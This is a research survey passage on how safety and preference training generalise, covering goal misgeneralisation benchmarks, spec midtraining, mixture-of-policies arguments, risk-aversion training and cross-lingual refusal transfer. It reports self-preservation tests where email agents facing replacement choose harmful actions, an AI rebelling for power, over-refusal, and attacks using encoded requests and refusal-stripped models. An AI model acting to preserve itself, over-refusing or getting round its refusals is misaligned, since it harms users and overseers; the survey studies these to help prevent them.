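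*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) formally defines a training environment as ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is optimal for both on every training distribution. A model that has learned the unintended goal can then behave optimally in training but wrongly on new prompts, even though its abilities are intact. Researchers call this goal misgeneralisation.

An ordinary transfer test may include no prompts where the two rules call for different responses, or may include some without anyone noticing. In several recent experiments, researchers therefore pick two rules, train the model only on examples that fit both, and then test it on prompts where the rules conflict.

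### A value and a style that always go together

Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Value Benchmark*, applied this design to moral values and matters of taste. Their deep values, which include justice, avoiding harm and respect for tradition, come from the philosopher W. D. Ross and from Schwartz's theory of basic values. Their shallow features are pairs of opposites, such as formal and informal address. In each trial, an imaginary user repeatedly chooses between two AI products and always picks the one that combines value $v_1$ with feature $s_1$ over the one that combines $v_2$ with $s_2$. The test then swaps the features, and the model has to predict whether the user would choose $v_1$ with $s_2$ or $v_2$ with $s_1$.

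In one trial, the user prefers legal software that avoids harming people and adapts to its user over software that corrects its past errors and always behaves the same way. The test question then swaps the pairings, so that one product avoids harming people and always behaves the same way, while the other corrects its past errors and adapts to its user.

The deep value generalisation rate (DVGR) is the share of the $K$ test questions on which the model follows the value:

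$$\text{DVGR} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{prediction}_i = (v_1, s_2)\big].$$

A model scores 1 if it always follows the value, 0 if it always follows the feature, and 0.5 if it guesses. Across nine models and about 105,000 answers, the overall score was 0.30, and every model scored below 0.5. The table also shows the results when the researchers asked the models to reason before answering, or explicitly told them to follow the deeper value.

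| Model, from highest to lowest rate | Ordinary prompt | Told to follow the value | Reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.24 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
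| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.21 |

Larger models did not do better than smaller ones. The smaller model scored higher in three of the five comparisons within a model family, though the average difference was only 0.07. All of these models are now old, and newer ones may behave differently.

The main limitation for preference tuning is that Ashkinaze and colleagues did no training. They put 5, 20 or 40 of the user's choices in the prompt, so the models learned the preferences in context. The benchmark therefore measures which explanation an already trained model tends to follow. Training on the same choices would change the model's weights and might lead it to follow the other explanation. They leave that experiment to future work.

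The number of examples made almost no difference (0.31 with the fewest, 0.30 with 20 or 40), and there is a simple reason to expect this. Write $V$ for the rule "this user follows the value" and $S$ for "this user follows the feature". After seeing the choices $D$, a rational observer's odds are

$$\frac{P(V \mid D)}{P(S \mid D)} = \frac{P(V)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(D \mid V)}{P(D \mid S)}.$$

Both rules predict every choice equally well, so the last factor is 1 however long the list grows, and the observer's starting opinion doesn't change. A DVGR of 0.30 corresponds to odds of 3 to 7. One example that broke the correlation would be far more informative than 40 that kept it. If users follow their rule 90% of the time, a single choice of the value over the feature multiplies these odds by 9 and raises the probability of $V$ to 79%.

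The models' answers therefore weren't strictly wrong, since someone who always buys the formal, fair product may care about formality. Ashkinaze and colleagues accept that predicting the value isn't always reasonable, and suggest that differences between models may be more informative than the raw rate. They also tested the materials on people, who picked the right product in 91% of cases when told the user's value and matched products to descriptions with 98% accuracy. Neither check measured how often people would choose the value after seeing only the ambiguous examples, so there is no human rate to compare with 0.30.

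The explicit instruction removed the ambiguity about what the researchers wanted, but the average rose only to 0.33. The models could accurately match values to products when the researchers named the values, so the difficulty seems to lie in working out which value a list of choices has in common. A style is probably easier to spot because it shows in every description. This may be why the models did worse when they reasoned first, because they often focused on the surface features in their written reasoning.

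### One cheese dataset, two sets of values

If a model's existing tendencies determine which lesson it learns from ambiguous data, a developer could try to change those tendencies first. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Model Spec Midtraining*. They generated a large, varied set of synthetic documents discussing a model spec, which is a developer's description of how its model should behave. They then trained a pretrained model to predict these documents before any fine-tuning on conversations.

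The fine-tuning data are chats in which the assistant states cheese preferences, such as liking cream cheese more than Brie. Someone could hold these preferences because cream cheese is cheap, because it is American, or for no further reason. The researchers wrote one spec that explains the preferences by affordability and another that explains them by pro-American values, and trained a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents about each. They then used SFT to train both copies on the same cheese chats. The copy trained on the affordability spec tended to prefer affordable options when asked about art, transport and fashion, while the copy trained on the pro-American spec took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions.

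A model trained on many documents praising affordability might favour cheap things without training on any cheese chats. Li and colleagues therefore included models that had the documents and general instruction tuning but no cheese data. Over four training runs, these models showed the intended values less strongly than models that had both the documents and the cheese data.

That control leaves a gap, because the cheese chats could also push a model towards cheap or American things by themselves. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, closed the gap with a fourth condition, a model with neither documents nor cheese chats. If $T$ is how strongly a model shows the trait, the quantity of interest is

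$$T_{\text{docs, chats}} - T_{\text{chats}} - T_{\text{docs}} + T_{\text{neither}}.$$

The interaction is positive when the documents and chats together have a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects, as expected if the documents change what the model learns from the chats. Baines and colleagues computed it for both values in six models. Six of the twelve results were clearly positive, one was marginal, and five were indistinguishable from zero. For Llama, the interaction was 0.16 for pro-American values and −0.04 for affordability. For Mistral's Nemo model, it was 0.01 and 0.20, respectively. They had to reconstruct some of the data and ran each condition once, so the variation between results may be partly noise. The effect still appears to be real in some models, but it is not reliable across them.

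Li and colleagues also tried the method on a safety problem. They wrote a spec on self-preservation, trained models on documents about it and then on single-turn chats, and tested them as email agents that discover they may be replaced and have an opportunity to do harm. The misalignment rate, averaged over these tests, was as follows:

| | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 68% | 54% |
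| SFT on chats with written reasoning | 48% | 14% |
| Documents, then SFT on chats | 5% | 7% |

When Baines and colleagues scored the released models themselves, they got 3% and 11% for the last row, so these numbers replicate reasonably well. With enough chat data, SFT with written reasoning caught up on Qwen3 and both methods came close to zero, so the documents may matter most when demonstrations are scarce. Google DeepMind's interpretability team adapted the method to Gemini 3 Flash in *Synthetic document finetuning for instilling positive traits* (2026). The team credits the chat stage with making the traits robust outside the training distribution.

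These tests all use SFT. The cheese "preferences" are statements for the model to imitate, not rankings of paired responses. Preference pairs have the same ambiguity, but the tests don't show whether documents would steer DPO or PPO equally well.

### How few examples tip the balance

Baines and colleagues then asked how long a motive learned from documents lasts. They invented a world in which an AI clerk assigns crews to trading voyages. The clerk's motive is either Coin, which is to minimise cost, or Charter, which is to follow a set of rules about qualifications and fair turns that never mention money. They trained GLM-4.5-Air, a model of about 110 billion parameters, on 190 million tokens of documents about one motive or the other, and then on 8,192 assignments. In the ambiguous version of the assignments, the clerk would always choose the same crew under either motive. In the other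 version, they replaced 164 of the assignments, or 2%, with ones that go against the motive in the documents.

| Documents read | Choices that follow the documents, after ambiguous SFT | The same, with 2% conflicting examples |
|---|---|---|
| Charter | 90% | 13% |
| Coin | 92% | 46% |

The researchers call this brittleness, and for a developer who relies on documents it is. But the 2% understates the evidence the model received, because the other 98% of the assignments carry no information about the motive. Every informative example contradicted the documents. A rational observer would have changed its mind completely, and the Coin model shifted less than that.

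The same result suggests that a developer may be able to weaken an unwanted rule with a few hundred examples in which following it gives the wrong answer. But the developer must first identify the rule, which is difficult. Real preference data also contain unplanned conflicts, which may favour different rules. When the researchers used 10% Charter examples, 10% Coin examples and 80% ambiguous ones, both motives weakened.

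Asking the model which motive it has would not have revealed the change. The two Charter models, with and without the conflicting examples, recited and endorsed the charter at about the same rate in ordinary chat, even though one followed it 90% of the time and the other 13%.

The documents also did not reliably make models follow rules that the SFT examples left out. In another run, the examples followed the charter openly but covered only five of its seven clauses. GLM-4.5-Air followed the other two 53% of the time after training on the charter documents, compared with 19% for a control model. For Gemma 3 27B, the rates were 37% and 26%. The documents' effect also depended on the type of training that came next. In a Gemma 4 model, they raised Charter choices by 34 points when followed by ambiguous SFT, but by only 8 when followed by GRPO on the same kind of task without written reasoning.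 With written reasoning, the model sometimes quoted the charter word for word but still chose the cheaper crew.

### Alice, Bob and the reweighting argument

Barzdukas, Peck and colleagues (2026), in *Demonstrating Generalization Failures via Mixtures of Conditional Policies*, offer a way to think about how reinforcement learning selects between rules a model already has. They built a model that contains two such rules, called Alice and Bob. Every prompt is a school science question preceded by the label "Distribution: A" or "Distribution: B". Alice answers questions labelled A and refuses those labelled B, while Bob does the opposite. Each response begins with the name of the rule that produced it.

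The researchers first used SFT to train Gemma 3 1B, a small open model, on equal numbers of Alice's and Bob's responses, until it answered as each about half the time. They then applied reinforcement learning to questions labelled A only, rewarding correct answers regardless of which name the model used. Accuracy on label A rose from 0.40 to 0.63, about the same as the original model's. On the same questions labelled B, it fell from 0.40 to 0. By then the model called itself Alice almost every time. These figures are averages over five runs, and training on label B instead reversed the results.

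The retained gain is −174%, so every bit of progress on the source came with a larger loss on the target.

The explanation treats the model as a weighted mixture, $\pi_w(y \mid x) = \sum_i w_i\, \pi_i(y \mid x)$, in which the component policies $\pi_i$ stay fixed and training changes only the weights. Let each weight be a softmax of adjustable numbers $\eta_i$, let $r_i$ be the average reward of component $i$ on the training prompts, and let $\bar R = \sum_i w_i r_i$ be the average for the whole mixture. Gradient ascent on the reward then changes the numbers at the rate

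$$\frac{d\eta_i}{dt} = w_i\,(r_i - \bar R).$$

Components that do better than average gain weight, and the rest lose it. Suppose two components, Alice and Bob, start with weights of one half, and on label A Alice gets a reward of 0.6 while Bob gets 0. The average reward is 0.3, so Alice's weight rises at a rate of 0.15 and Bob's falls at the same rate. This continues until Bob's weight is close to zero. Only Bob could answer questions labelled B, so accuracy on them falls to almost zero too. No training prompt had that label, so the reward did not reflect the loss.

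Barzdukas and colleagues prove that the weight of every component with less than the highest training reward tends to zero. More importantly for ambiguous preference data, they also prove that if two components share the highest reward, the one that starts with more weight increases its lead for as long as inferior components remain. Training therefore strengthens the model's initial leaning. This could be why GRPO favoured the cheaper crews in the trading experiment, if the profit rule started with more weight there, but nobody has tested that explanation.

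The construction also worked with other base models, including one with 27 billion parameters, and with two different question sets in place of the labels. With six labels and twenty policies that each answer on three of them, training on labels A, D and F raised accuracy on those labels to about 60% and lowered it to zero on the other three. In another version, the labels were years. After each round of training on a new year, the model answered questions from that year but still refused those from 2027, the last year in the set. This is a problem for any plan to keep a model reliable by retraining it on recent tasks.

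This hand-built example refutes the claim that training a model to improve a skill on one set of prompts can't worsen its performance on another set that needs the same skill. It also shows that performance on the second set can fall without a loss of ability. It can't show how often this happens, because the researchers built in the refusals. An ordinary model has no fixed set of named policies, and training changes what its policies do as well as how often they appear. The experiment also rewarded correct answers rather than preferred ones. The argument would apply to PPO or GRPO with any reward model, but not directly to an offline method such as DPO.

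### Risk aversion at new stakes and in new formats

Trained risk aversion is a more natural test because nobody builds the wrong rule into the model. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, start from a proposal to limit the damage a misaligned AI might do. An AI that prefers a likely, modest payment to a small chance of enormous power would have less reason to rebel, and people could pay it to cooperate. But developers can only afford to train this preference on small sums, and it has to hold when the stakes are vast.

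The target rule is constant absolute risk aversion, with utility $u(x) = -e^{-0.01x}$ for $x$ dollars. A gamble is worth the sure sum that has the same average utility. A coin flip for $100 is therefore worth

$$-100 \ln\!\big(0.5\,e^{-1} + 0.5\big) \approx \$38,$$

where a risk-neutral agent would value it at $50. A cruder rule, "take a quarter off the expected value", fits this choice about as well. At higher stakes the two rules differ enormously. Under the target rule, a coin flip for any prize at all, however large, is worth less than $70. The crude rule would value a coin flip for a trillion dollars at hundreds of billions.

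Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on gambles with prizes of up to $100 and tested it on prizes many orders of magnitude larger. Before training, it chose the safe option, called Cooperate, in about 2% of the largest gambles. SFT on worked answers and a variant of SFT that includes exactly tied options both raised the rate to about 70%. DPO raised it to 52%, and activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to the network's internal state as it runs, raised it to 39%. Part of the learned caution also carried over to choices about computing time, lives saved and a user's money, according to the team's post about the study. The best models still took the risky option about a third of the time, and the researchers call the results encouraging but insufficient.

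DPO's lower score isn't good evidence that it generalises worse than SFT. DPO was trained on 600 preference pairs, while SFT was trained on 1,000 worked answers. The DPO pairs also compared the right answer only with the risk-neutral one. A separate reward model ranked cautious reasoning above the alternatives 99.6% of the time, but as the team notes, ranking finished answers is easier than producing one.

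A model can reach a high Cooperate rate by learning the target rule or by simply learning to play safe. When every prize is worth thousands of dollars or more, the utility curve is practically flat, and the target rule reduces to choosing the option with the smaller chance of a bad outcome, so playing safe scores just as well. Distinguishing the two requires gambles that a properly calibrated agent should accept.

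Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, included such gambles and also changed the format. They trained models to match the responses of a copy prompted with a description of a risk-averse character. The training situations were open-ended, without the benchmark's menus of options and numerical odds. They compared these models with others trained on those menus using Zhang and colleagues' methods. The new tests placed the decision within a longer task, required a tool call, replaced numbers with words such as "likely", or removed the menu.

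On two Qwen models, the best character-trained version chose correctly in 90% and 95% of these cases, compared with 46% to 57% for the menu-trained models. On two Gemma models, the menu-trained versions did as well or better. The 90% and 95% figures are somewhat inflated because they come from the best of twelve descriptions and each test had only about 65 items.

The errors are more informative than the averages. Without a menu, the menu-trained models often still used the template of the cautious answers in their training data, but then staked the whole budget on the gamble. After character training, the larger Gemma model instead refused every gamble near the point of indifference that it should have accepted, so it had learned to avoid risk but not how much risk to avoid. Character training also unintentionally made all four models more inclined to take rewards sooner.

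### What a built-in conflict adds

When a win rate is lower on news articles than on Reddit posts, the cause could be the judge, the references, the length of the articles, a lack of ability, or a rule that worked only on Reddit. In the designs above, the researchers know in advance which answer each rule would give, so every response counts for one rule or the other. In most of these designs, they can score the answers by direct matching, which avoids the errors of a model judge. They can also keep the questions identical, as with Alice and Bob, which rules out differences in difficulty.

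These experiments sacrifice some realism. In the Deep Value Benchmark the correlation between value and feature is perfect, which Ashkinaze and colleagues describe as a worst case. Real preference data contain many partial correlations. For example, the better answer is usually longer, but not always, and the exceptions help distinguish quality from length. The trading experiment suggests that even a few exceptions matter a great deal, so a failure rate measured under perfect confounding doesn't estimate a real chatbot's failure rate. The risk-aversion tests come closest to a practical problem, but they too use imaginary money, and a model may treat a question about 10 to the power of 70 dollars as a puzzle.

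These tests can also only detect a rule that somebody thought of. One response is to measure what else changes when a model learns a single value. *Mapping the space of LLM values* (2026), a research note, reports training Olmo 2 7B with DPO on one prohibition at a time, such as not telling white lies or not using stereotypes, and then testing it on all nine. The effect of training on prohibition $i$ on obedience to prohibition $j$ is the share of the remaining room for improvement that it closed,

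$$M_{ij} = \frac{a_{ij} - a_{0j}}{1 - a_{0j}},$$

with $a_{0j}$ the rate of obedience before training and $a_{ij}$ the rate afterwards. A rise from 40% to 55% gives 0.25.

The pattern of side effects was fairly stable. Repeating the procedure on different splits of the data gave a rank correlation of about 0.8 with the original pattern, and training a different model gave about 0.63. Predicting the pattern before training is harder. The similarity between a model's internal representations of two values correlated at only about 0.32 with the effect that training on one had on the other, which accounts for roughly a tenth of the variation in ranks. With predictions this weak, a developer would still have to train the model to find out which other values had changed. *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations* (2026) extends the approach to SFT as well as DPO, on four base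 models.

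## Refusing harmful requests of kinds not seen in training

A model tuned to refuse requests for help with hacking may have learned not to help people do harm, or it may have learned to refuse anything that mentions hacking. Both rules fit the training judgments. A model following the first rule would refuse to help with an assault but answer a harmless question about how hackers work, while a model following the second would do the opposite. A test of transfer therefore needs harmful prompts of a new kind and harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

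### What researchers hold out

The most direct test is to hold out a category of harm, for example by tuning on cybercrime and testing on violence. But categories overlap. A threat sent from a hacked account, for example, belongs to both. Janiak and colleagues instead used whole datasets as targets, and note that each safety dataset covers so many domains that clean held-out splits are hard to define.

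Datasets also differ in difficulty. Before any safety tuning, Janiak and colleagues' SFT model answered a far larger share of the harmful requests from DataAdvisor, one of the two targets, than of those from the source. A fairer measure of transfer is therefore the share of these harmful answers that the tuning removed. DPO removed 92% on the source, and 81% and 97% on the two targets. ORPO removed 56% on the source, and 28% and 50% on the targets. By this measure, DPO's refusals transferred almost completely, while ORPO had a smaller effect on the source and lost half of that effect on one of the targets.

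Holding out a language allows a cleaner comparison, because researchers can translate the same requests without changing their content. But a model may write nonsense in a language it handles poorly, and nonsense counts as safe under most safety scores.

Format covers the other ways a request can look unfamiliar, such as unusual phrasing or encoded text. Unfamiliar phrasing alone has sharply reduced refusals in earlier models.

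### Over-refusal

Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests that look harmful, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer program. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score on any set of harmful prompts, so a refusal rate on new harmful requests means little without the refusal rate on harmless ones.

Suppose an untuned model refuses 30% of harmful requests in a new category and 5% of similar harmless ones. After tuning, it refuses 80% of the harmful requests and 60% of the harmless ones. Its safety score has risen by 50 points, but the difference between the two rates has fallen from 25 points to 20. This difference is Youden's J again, applied to the model's refusals instead of a judge's verdicts. The tuned model has become more cautious without getting better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

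More tuning can increase false refusals. When Janiak and colleagues trained with PPO, they chose the KL penalty to keep divergence from the reference model below 6, because false refusals rose steeply beyond that point. Their final PPO and DPO models seldom refused harmless requests, but those requests came from general instruction datasets, so few would have looked dangerous. The results therefore don't show how the models would respond to, for example, a nurse asking about lethal doses.

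Janiak and colleagues scored whether a model that declined a harmful request also offered ethical alternatives or guidance. This matters because a model can do well on both refusal rates and still be of little use to a worried person who phrased a question badly.

### From cybercrime to violence

Besides their tests on summaries and forum questions, Karouzos and colleagues held out a category of harm. From PKU-SafeRLHF, they used about 12,300 pairs of responses to cybercrime requests as the source and 6,800 examples about violence and physical harm as the target. They scored each model by the share of its responses that OpenAI's moderation filter did not flag.

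The untuned Llama scored 38.40 on cybercrime and 32.90 on violence. SFT on the cybercrime data barely moved either score, leaving violence at around 40 and cybercrime about 4 points higher. Karouzos and colleagues take this to confirm that refusing cybercrime does not transfer to violence. But the model had hardly learned to refuse cybercrime, so there was almost nothing to transfer.

The model may have learned so little because the labels mark the safer of two responses even when both are harmful, and SFT then teaches the model to imitate the marked response. Filtering out such pairs helped DPO in Xu and colleagues' safety experiment.

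Olmo gives better evidence, because some of its runs did learn from the source:

| Olmo 3 7B | Cybercrime | Violence | Retained gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untuned | 35.94 | 48.22 | – |
| SFT, then ORPO | 47.66 | 41.88 | −54% |
| SFT, then GRPO | 46.34 | 46.63 | −15% |
| SFT, then KTO | 65.74 | 61.56 | 45% |
| DPO without SFT | 55.20 | 58.12 | 51% |
| KTO without SFT | 74.52 | 76.49 | 73% |
| SFT on a teacher's responses about violence | 99.78 | 95.64 | – |
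| The same, then DPO | 74.52 | 63.14 | – |

KTO applied directly to the untuned model reached 76.49 on violence, compared with 58.12 for direct DPO, and its gain on violence was nearly three quarters of its gain on cybercrime. So training on judgments about cybercrime did change how this model handled violence. With ORPO and GRPO, the cybercrime score rose by 10 points or more, but the violence score fell slightly. The generalisation gap alone would not show this. GRPO's gap is close to zero only because its cybercrime score rose to about the level of its violence score, which started higher.

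Karouzos and colleagues recommend KTO as the best balance of safety and robustness when no teacher model is available. That advice depends heavily on leaving out SFT. On Llama, KTO scored 70.50 on violence without SFT and 35.50 with it. A developer who wants a usable assistant can't normally skip SFT. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that KTO benefits from learning from separate good and bad examples rather than pairs, but this doesn't explain why doing SFT first would cancel the benefit.

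Pseudo-labelling produced the highest scores. The teacher model was instructed to answer the violence prompts by declining firmly, acknowledging the user's need and suggesting lawful alternatives. Models trained on these answers scored over 95% on violence in most runs. PPO was an exception on both models. On Olmo, PPO seems to have changed almost nothing, since its gap stayed within a point of the untuned model's under every strategy.

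The cybercrime score is more informative about transfer. It passed 99% in nearly all of the same runs, although the teacher's answers concerned only violence. In effect, these runs tested transfer in the opposite direction, and it was almost perfect. A model could score this well by learning the general unwillingness to help with harm that the teacher's answers share, or by learning to refuse every request, since every prompt in the synthetic data called for a refusal. Testing a few hundred harmless prompts would distinguish these explanations, but the study reports no refusal rate on harmless prompts.

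The other exception was DPO on Olmo. SFT on the teacher's answers had brought the violence score to 95.64, and adding DPO on the same material cut it to 63.14. KTO and ORPO left it above 95. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that DPO's contrast between preferred and rejected responses can overwrite what SFT taught. This would fit the finding that DPO can lower the probability of preferred responses along with rejected ones, but the result comes from a single run, and DPO caused no such drop on Llama. The drop on Olmo is a reason for developers to measure safety again after every training stage, including stages meant to improve it.

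### What a moderation filter counts as safe

An output filter checks for harmful content. It doesn't detect whether the model refused or measure whether the answer was useful. A polite refusal passes, but so does a change of subject, a string of nonsense or a harmful answer too vague to be flagged. Some of the untuned models' outputs probably passed this way, because a pretrained model often continues a question with more questions instead of answering it. Karouzos and colleagues also cut every response off after 128 tokens, so an answer that began with harmless preliminaries could pass because the harmful part was cut off.

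The filter may also detect some harms better than others, which would create a false gap, as an uneven model judge would. Human raters could check how much of the reported gaps is false by labelling a sample of responses from each category as refusing, complying or failing to answer.

### Detoxification across languages

The clearest success in transferring safety training is in reducing toxic language, not in refusing requests. In *Preference Tuning For Toxicity Mitigation Generalizes Across Languages*, Li, Yong and Bach (2024) trained several multilingual models with DPO on 24,576 English pairs, each with a toxic and a harmless continuation of the same text. They gave the models about 1,000 toxic openings in each of 17 languages and sampled 25 short continuations per opening. For the 1.3-billion-parameter mGPT, the chance that at least one of the 25 was toxic, averaged over the languages,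 fell from 46.8% to 3.9% after training.

The effect was smaller in the larger models. Those with 7 or 8 billion parameters started between 49% and 64% and ended between 14.5% and 23.2%. Li and colleagues think this is very likely because they trained less than 2% of these models' parameters but all of mGPT's. Training also made the continuations somewhat less fluent, as measured by how well a separate language model could predict them, and in the larger models it made them less varied.

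To explain the transfer, Li and colleagues looked inside mGPT. Each layer of the network has a component (the MLP) that adds a weighted sum of fixed vectors to the model's internal representation $x$ of the text:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(x) = \sum_j \phi(k_j \cdot x)\, v_j.$$

Here $\phi$ is a fixed nonlinear function. The key vector $k_j$ determines which inputs activate unit $j$, and the value vector $v_j$ determines which words the unit makes more likely. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise toxic English comments and picked the 100 value vectors most similar to it. They found that 36 of the corresponding units were active when the model continued toxic English openings.

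Both halves of these units were multilingual. A single value vector promoted words for the same toxic subject in several languages, and toxic openings in many languages activated the same keys. When the researchers manually turned down the 36 units, out of 196,608 in the model, average toxicity across the 17 languages fell from 0.175 to 0.032. The units were also less active in every language after English DPO. If toxic text in Spanish and English activates the same units, training that makes them less active in English will also make them less active in Spanish.

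The intervention shows that these units can drive toxicity, and the drop in activity shows that DPO affects them. Neither proves that they account for the whole effect of DPO, which changes all the model's weights. However, this explanation correctly predicts that transfer is strongest for languages that the model represents much as it does English. Li and colleagues measured this similarity by how reliably the model's representation of a sentence picked out its English translation, and it correlated at 0.73 with the reduction in toxicity. Toxicity fell least in Hindi, Korean, Arabic and Czech, which had the fewest tokens in mGPT's pretraining data. The toxicity classifier does not cover the rarest languages, so the average reduction probably overstates the method's effect across languages.

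### Refusals across languages

Li and colleagues contrast their result with earlier studies, in which training a model to refuse malicious instructions transferred poorly to other languages. The difference is plausible, because suppressing a small group of units can remove the words that make a continuation toxic. To refuse a harmful request, which may contain no offensive words, the model has to recognise what the answer would be used for.

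Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, tested refusals directly in 12 European languages. They started with versions of Llama 3.1 from which other developers had removed refusal behaviour, then used DPO to teach it again. Every preferred response was a refusal and every rejected one a harmful answer. The table gives the percentage of harmful test requests that got a harmful answer. The low-resource languages are Polish, Czech, Slovak, Slovenian, Lithuanian and Latvian.

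| Languages in DPO training | Pairs | 8B, English | 8B, low-resource | 70B, English | 70B, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (refusals removed) | 0 | 74.71 | 58.99 | 81.14 | 68.69 |
| English only | 2,889 | 0.94 | 3.29 | 0.05 | 9.06 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 0.57 | 3.85 | 0.43 | 5.18 |
| All except English | 31,779 | 2.50 | 2.89 | 2.36 | 2.86 |
| All 12 | 34,668 | 1.21 | 5.98 | 0.00 | 0.77 |

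Krasnodębska and colleagues conclude that training in English alone is not enough. The 70B results support this, since English-only training left 9.06% harmful answers in the low-resource languages and nearly 20% in Slovenian, compared with 0.77% on average after training in all 12 languages. But at 8B, the model trained only on English did better in the low-resource languages than the one trained on all 12, even though it had a twelfth of the data.

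English-only training transferred well even at 70B, removing 87% of the harmful answers in the low-resource languages. The remaining harmful answers could still matter to a company with millions of users. The training sets grew with the number of languages, so it is unclear whether the extra languages or the extra pairs made the difference. A run with 34,668 English pairs would settle that.

The starting point probably made transfer easier. These models had once refused harmful requests in several languages, so DPO may have mostly restored this behaviour. The test requests also came from the same generator as the training requests and covered the same 14 categories of crime, so only the language was new.

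More safety data doesn't always help, even when the data consist of good refusals. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained three open models to imitate refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini. All three then gave harmful answers more often on a multilingual test, by up to 16.6 percentage points, and the effect on languages outside the training data varied by model. These models had already been safety-tuned, whereas Karouzos and colleagues' student models had not, which may be why a teacher's refusals helped those students so much.

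### Abilities that reach further than refusals

A common explanation for such failures is that a model's abilities generalise further than its safety training. Pretraining covers far more languages and formats than safety training does, and the model learns to connect different ways of saying the same thing. It can therefore understand a request well enough to answer it, even though its tuning never taught it to decline.

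The rate of harmful answers can be written roughly as

$$h = c\,(1-s),$$

where $c$ is the share of harmful requests that the model is able to answer and $s$ is the share of those that it refuses. In a language the model barely knows, $c$ might be 20%. With $s$ at 50%, it gives harmful answers to 10% of requests and looks fairly safe. If a later version can answer 80% of requests and its refusals are no better, the rate rises to 40%. A low rate of harmful answers in a rare language may thus reflect inability, and it can get worse as models improve even if nobody touches the safety training.

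Meta's chat version of Llama 3.1 8B fits the first half of this account. In Krasnodębska and colleagues' test, it gave harmful answers to 0.60% of the English requests and 34.55% of the Latvian ones, so it understood Latvian well enough to give harmful answers but refused far less often than in English. The 70B version complicates the second half, because it is more capable but gave harmful answers to only 5.64% of the Latvian requests. Greater ability may help a model recognise a harmful request as well as answer it, in which case $c$ and $s$ rise together and the outcome depends on which rises faster.

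Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, asked whether models fail on unfamiliar harmful requests because they lack the relevant knowledge. They found that models with ordinary refusal training often failed on such requests, but did much better when the researchers sampled several answers to each request and kept the best. They inferred that the models have the knowledge but use it inconsistently.

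That inference needs some care, because a model that gives a safe answer 20% of the time, independently on each attempt, has a $1 - 0.8^8$, or 83%, chance of giving at least one in eight attempts. More attempts will therefore improve the result unless safe answers are almost absent. Still, the result shows that the model can produce safe answers, so it is reasonable to look for a way to elicit them. Wang and colleagues propose having the model reason from written safety guidelines.

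### Teaching the rules in words

OpenAI had applied a similar idea to o1, its first line of reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) starts from the observation that ordinary safety training makes a model infer the rules from labelled examples. The new method teaches the text of the rules. It has four steps:

1. Train a reasoning model to be helpful, with no safety data.
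2. Put the relevant safety policy in front of each training prompt, have the model reason about the policy and answer, and keep the answers that a reward model with access to the policy scores highly.
3. Remove the policy from the prompts and use SFT on what is left, so that the model learns to recall the policy unaided.
4. Apply reinforcement learning, with the same reward model supplying the score.

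This should transfer across languages and encodings because the model first works out what a request means and then compares that meaning with a rule, so the original form should matter less by the time it decides. OpenAI gives the example of an encoded request for help in evading the police. In its chain of thought, o1 decoded the text, identified the encoding as an attempt to trick it, went through the policy and refused. In the terms of the formula above, the ability that lets the model read the request also helps it refuse.

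OpenAI reports strong generalisation to safety scenarios outside the training distribution, but its announcement gives no figures. A single decoded message shows that transfer can happen, but not how often it does. To measure that, one could train one copy of the model with all non-English and encoded requests left out of its safety training and a second copy with them included, then compare the two on the same held-out requests. If both refuse equally often, the first copy has applied the rules to these kinds of requests without training examples of them.

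The announcement measures refusal and over-refusal together. On StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and XSTest, a set of harmless ones that resemble harmful ones, o1 did better on the combination than GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. So o1 did not achieve its refusals by being more cautious in general. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the written rules, because o1 also reasoned before answering and GPT-4o did not. A reasoning model with conventional safety training would have been a better control.

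Later work suggests that the reasoning has to transfer too. BlueDot's *Multilingual Safety Alignment Is Not "Just Translate the Prompt"* describes a small project that used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and extended about 1,000 safety examples with written reasoning to other languages. Whether the chain of thought was translated along with the prompt could determine whether the model was safe in other languages or only in English. A model this small may not connect English reasoning with a prompt in another language as readily as o1 would, so the finding may not apply to large models.

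Reasoning can also lead a model to comply with a harmful request, for instance when it invents an innocent purpose for the request. *Deliberative alignment* depends on the model recalling the right policy and applying it honestly, and the model still has habits from pretraining. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes unsafe behaviour in models trained this way to the base model, and uses that attribution to make their answers safer without further training.

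## From chat training to agents with tools: Anthropic's blackmail tests

When a user asks a chat model for help with a crime, the harmful idea comes from the user. A model working as an agent chooses its own steps towards a goal, so it can do harm that nobody asked for. It reads files, sends emails and runs programs through software tools, often without a person checking each step. A developer whose safety data consist of chats is relying on the behaviour learned from them to transfer to this kind of work.

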